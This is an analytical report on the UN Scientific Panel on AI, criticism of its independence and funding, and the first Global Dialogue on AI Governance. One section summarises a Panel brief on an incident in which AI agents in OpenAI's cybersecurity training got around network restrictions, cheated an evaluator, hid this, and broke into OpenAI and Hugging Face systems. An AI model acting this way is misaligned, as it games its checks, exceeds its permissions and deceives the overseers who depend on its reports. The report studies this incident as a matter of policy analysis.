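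Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He says the procedures are missing because governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, the plenary's rules cover conflicts of interest and how reports are prepared, the matters on which critics have since pressed the AI Panel hardest.

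### Does it duplicate other work?

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the Panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already worked on AI. The Panel answered that it is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. That distinction is fair. Staff from both agencies also serve in the Panel's secretariat.

The overlap with the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs, is harder to dismiss. The Panel cited the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma, for the gap between what companies and outsiders know about safety, and for the weakness of current governance instruments. The Panel therefore added little new on the risks of advanced AI. Agreement between the two reports is also weak evidence that either is right, since one cites the other and they share a chair.

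The Panel adds more of its own on languages, farming, schools, children's rights and the needs of poorer countries. Because the General Assembly appointed its members, governments outside the leading AI powers also have more reason to regard the assessment as theirs.

### Undeclared interests

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of how the Panel works, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). They objected that the Panel had published neither its members' declarations of interest nor a method for settling disagreements. They did not doubt the members' integrity and said they had no evidence of capture. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel.

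In the Panel's defence, its members are UN "experts on mission", who promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But that promise does not cover salaries, shares or research grants. The 2025 resolution requires members to disclose such interests, though not to the public.

Declarations of interest can reasonably be kept confidential. Tucker and colleagues noted that the IPCC does this and has a standing committee review them, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They wanted the AI Panel to publish its members' declarations and to have a review committee, with rules on when a member must step aside. The committee matters more, because declarations are not a safeguard unless someone examines them.

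At least two members work for large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified Joëlle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. There is a good case for including them, since private firms build most leading models and know things about them that outsiders do not. Two people cannot dictate a text to 38 others, but they could influence a passage that affects their employer, and the report does not show who drafted which part. Mila said that several members of its community had also contributed. Published declarations would also help with doubts such as Ukraine's about the expert nominated by Russia.

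The Panel's members claimed only a "broad consensus" and noted that nobody was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues thought this smoothed over differences that the Panel had a mandate to document. The members did describe conflicting employment studies and economic forecasts that differed tenfold, but those were disagreements among other researchers. The report does not show where the 40 members themselves differed or how confident they were in each finding.

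### Donors without amounts

The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power depended on three rich states and a fund financed by technology wealth. Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, whose editors disclosed that the publication has also received Omidyar money.

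Governments created the Panel without new money, which left it little choice but to seek donations. But publishing the amounts would cost nothing. Tucker and colleagues also suggested pooling contributions so that no donor could tie its money to a particular piece of work.

The issue returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which it assessed. According to the investigation, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but they make it harder to argue that an acknowledgements page is sufficient disclosure.

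### A secretariat that many states had not wanted

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states had been unwilling to give it that role, preferring to draw on a working group of all UN agencies with AI mandates. Tucker and colleagues objected that the office has its own policy agenda, and asked for a firewall between the office and the scientific work.

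The Panel replied to such concerns in a press release for its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stating that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the findings need no UN approval. The staff list partly supports this. The nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies other than the digital office, and the three people who helped with drafting worked for the United Nations University and answered to the Panel on content.

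Even so, the office helped review the candidates, and its staff raise money for the Panel and handle its press. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. These roles do not involve writing the findings, but together they could give the office influence over the Panel.

### Whose evidence, and which risks

Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of inconsistency for warning that developers assess their own systems, then relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This evidence included the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles. The criticism applies best to the Panel's account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, because the account draws on Anthropic's own publications. But the account also draws on evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and could check the results against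 its own code. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Better evidence often does not exist, because only developers have full access to their models. The Panel could still have marked which figures came from companies that sell AI products.

The same critics thought the Panel gave too much prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and too little attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They thought these priorities resembled the research interests of the Panel's best-known members. The report's structure does not support this criticism very well. Of its eight main findings, only those on measurement and agents discuss deception or loss of control at length. The others concern concentration, inequality, useful applications, disinformation and human rights.

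The complaint about method is stronger. The Panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, and its list of evidence gaps omits the likelihood of losing control, on which experts disagree sharply. A reader more worried about catastrophe could object to the same omission. States also had their own priorities. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February, China asked for capacity-building to be a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

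### Who is to blame when an AI system misbehaves

Other critics thought the Panel wrote too little about the people who make AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced the problem to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". This wording omits both the "human-defined objectives" in the OECD's 2019 definition and the word "designed", which the European Union's AI Act still uses.

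Salvaggio acknowledged that the Panel's chapter on human rights and information blamed most harm on design and deployment decisions. The report also describes how private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The definition therefore poorly reflects the rest of the report, but governments may copy it into law without the surrounding chapters.

The argument became more concrete on 21 September, less than three months after the preliminary report, when the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed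 the individual steps, according to the Panel's page on the brief.

The members used disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In Bengio's summary, three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The members concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but they did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was.

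In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied that nothing had gone wrong with the model. They argued that OpenAI had given agents a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also objected to the brief's language, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The brief includes a note that such words do not imply a humanlike mind, but "willingly" does suggest a motive, and they were right to object.

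The two accounts of the incident are closer than the critics suggested. In its press release, the Panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and the brief attributed the agents' goal-directed behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". The accounts differ mainly on what would remain after OpenAI repaired its security. The Panel thought current training methods could still produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and conceal it. If so, better security would contain the behaviour without removing its cause.

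The critics wanted the Panel to put more weight on making companies pay for the damage they cause, an approach that would not depend on disputed forecasts of catastrophe. The brief does discuss civil liability, along with the difficulty of proving what caused a harm and of covering losses too large for one firm. The Panel's mandate prevents it from recommending a liability law, but the Panel can assess the evidence on whether such laws make companies more careful. It has listed the effectiveness of governance instruments as a possible subject for a later brief.

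## The first Global Dialogue and how it was judged

The Panel presented its preliminary report on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first Dialogue in Geneva. The president of the General Assembly had launched the Dialogue in September 2025 at an informal meeting in New York, during the week when world leaders give their yearly speeches. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, found most countries united in wanting cooperation on AI, above all to narrow the digital divide, with only the United States objecting. China sided closely with developing countries and warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

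### Six months of consultations

The Assembly's president chose the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. In the first half of 2026 they consulted governments and others online and in person, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

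*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reported that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The suggestions came only from those who chose to write in, so the rankings do not measure world opinion. The two priorities also conflict less than the rankings suggest. A government without trained regulators or computing power cannot test an AI system for safety, and the UN can provide training.

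The co-chairs also asked how they should organise the Dialogue and what it could add to existing meetings. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, credited them with not assuming that the Dialogue would be useful.

### Two days in Geneva

The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Ministers and other heads of delegation read national statements on both days, and a closing session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" covered how the many existing AI initiatives fit together. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the sessions on safety and on human rights running at the same time on the second morning, so a delegate who came alone had to choose one. López said at the end that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers.

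Tammsaar told the closing ceremony that more than 4,200 people had registered, from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 member states, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Other figures vary:

| Source | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs, closing ceremony | More than 4,200 registered | Nearly 170 |
| EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |
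| FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a German political foundation | Around 4,000 | More than 170 |
| CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* | More than 3,000 | 163 |

The lower figures probably leave out people who registered but did not come. The UN's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 delegations, so at least 30 of the 193 member states sent nobody, though all were entitled to a seat. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless wrote that all 193 had sat at the same table.

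Even so, this was a much wider group than earlier AI meetings had attracted. The Advisory Body had counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives. Even if all the other 75 member states came to Geneva, well over 80 of those 118 must have come too. Their attendance shows that these governments thought the meeting worth a delegation, but not whether anyone listened to them or whether they changed any laws as a result.

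### What Guterres asked for

Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he wanted countries to agree on minimum standards for the most advanced systems and on ways to evaluate their risks. His red lines included a rule that people, not machines, must make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing.

His most specific proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge, set out in the transcript of the opening, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. It has three rules for any system that a child can reach:

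- Companies must test it for risks to children, under independent oversight, before they deploy it.
- Companies must not let it generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human help.

Guterres also repeated an appeal he had made two weeks earlier for large AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He again called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

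All of this depends on companies and governments volunteering. Parents and campaigners have some leverage over a company that has signed a pledge, but Guterres did not name any company that had agreed to sign one.

Work on training had progressed further. More than 20 member states had nominated centres for the capacity-building network that Guterres proposed in 2025, and those centres had drafted a framework for working together. UN agencies also presented a catalogue of 623 of their AI projects. Only 87 involved more than one UN body, which suggests that the UN has yet to coordinate the help it offers. Guterres said he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations on the AI fund, a year after he reported on ways to pay for it.

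### The American delegation

More than 60 ministers came to Geneva, but the United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, spoke for the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The United States had not ruled out all cooperation. A month earlier, a State Department official had opposed global AI standards but seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Such coordination might include protecting children. An American official did speak at the Dialogue, but was not senior enough to suggest that the White House cared much about the result. Aneja and Gupta wrote of the "absence" of the United States,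 but they were more accurate in saying that it chose to stay "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue.

### What the co-chairs' summary contains

López and Tammsaar released their summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University. The UN's abstract, UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

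- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
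- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

A government could accept all four without changing any policy. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments' views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

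The summary is not binding. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs, two ambassadors, write it themselves from what they heard. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, so a state that disagrees with a sentence has no need to object. At the opening, Tammsaar had hoped for "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI", referring to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945, but governments had no treaty to sign in Geneva. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) therefore overstated the outcome when it reported that the Dialogue, rather than individual speakers, had "called for" such a system.

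Countries seem to agree especially little on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three international lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the national statements and concluded that the subject divides countries. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and none to human rights in those of Japan and Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law".

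However, silence on human rights in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and the Group of 77 had accepted human rights as a topic for the Dialogue in the 2025 resolution. A joint text for more than 130 countries can also leave out what some of them want. Uruguay, a member that had spoken for the bloc in February, went further in its own Geneva statement than the bloc did.

The lawyers thought access to AI technology was the most promising subject for real commitments because it fits the UN's work on development and came up repeatedly. Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained that model developers, cloud providers and chip makers sometimes restrict access, and offered to share Russian experience in building models. Agreement that access matters does not settle who should supply the technology or on what terms.

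### Governments and developing countries

Almost every verdict on the Dialogue comes from people who took part or who work on UN policy, and most date from the first three months after it. They are good evidence of how the sessions ran, but little evidence of effects on laws or companies, which would take longer to appear.

In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union called the Dialogue "a unique moment" because all UN members could discuss AI governance in a dedicated meeting. It also stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. Its representative was speaking at the meeting itself, so he was praising the format, not any result.

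Developing countries had more practical demands. In its statement, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress (South Centre, 2026). Chile's science minister, speaking near the end, also wanted to move "from intention to action". López recalled a delegate from a small country who had said, "We are here not to be a footnote." Such countries got a hearing in Geneva, but the financing the South Centre asked for would have to come from elsewhere.

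Aneja and Gupta questioned the demand for access, arguing that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself and so avoids asking who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. This is a fair challenge to some UN language, but the co-chairs' summary distinguishes access from the capacity to shape and govern AI. That capacity also makes it easier for a country to reject an AI product.

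### Civil-society groups

In a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as an important start. They praised the co-chairs and wanted them to keep holding online and regional consultations. They complained mostly that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part, and that the programme left few chances for governments and other participants to talk directly. They also asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

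The coalitions published their assessment before the summary came out, hoping to influence it. They wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. None of the four areas of convergence includes a ban on any particular use of AI. The co-chairs may still have considered the request, since they were describing points governments agreed on and the coalitions were asking for more.

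Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva straight after the Dialogue were also concerned about whether anyone uses such contributions. They agreed that the UN and similar bodies had created places to exchange views but did not show how outside input affected the outcome. The next co-chairs could easily address part of this by publishing which proposals they took up and why they left out others.

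Aneja and Gupta's larger objection was that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms years earlier, so discussing them again was of limited use. They wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from harms with ample evidence, and to use those harms to list what companies and governments must disclose. The Dialogue could not enforce that list, but regulators and public buyers of AI could use it, and it would give them more than the first meeting did.

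### The experts at the Brookings forum

On 23 July the Forum for Cooperation on AI met to discuss the summer's AI summits. Tanner and colleagues published a summary without names, so readers cannot tell who held which view or how many agreed. Several participants were optimistic. They liked that the Panel's report had widened the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building to include safety and security, and more than one thought Geneva was the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

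Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models. They agreed that American involvement would improve the odds of success in any international forum. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new frameworks.

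PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an opinion piece, supported this doubt by arguing that the two countries dominate advanced AI and that neither government seems keen to open its laboratories to international oversight. It also offered some hope, since nuclear safeguards had looked politically impossible too in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. The Advisory Body had considered the nuclear comparison weak. In Geneva, Romania's delegate welcomed talks already under way between "leading AI powers", but those talks are bilateral and exclude most countries.

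China is also setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai later in July 2026.

### The calendar after Geneva

On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the next co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, because they must also lead the consultations in which governments are to agree on "common understandings". The Center on International Cooperation noted that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

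| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Compact, which receives the common understandings |
| 2028 | Third Dialogue, due in Geneva if the present terms continue |
| February 2029 | The first Panel members complete their three-year terms |

Tanner and colleagues made two statements about this calendar that do not match the 2025 resolution. They wrote that the May session would coincide with the high-level review, but the UN General Assembly placed the review in its eighty-second session, which opens four months later. They also reported a view at the forum that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, but the resolution makes it annual, alternating between Geneva and New York, and sets no final year. That mistake is understandable because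 the resolution names the accompanying events only for 2026 and 2027. The Assembly may reconsider the terms during the review but does not have to, so the Dialogue could continue as it is if governments fail to agree on changes.

The next Secretary-General will take over before any of this happens. Under the resolution, whoever holds the office must keep supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. The child safety pledge and the environmental appeal to companies were Guterres's own initiatives, which his successor is free to drop.
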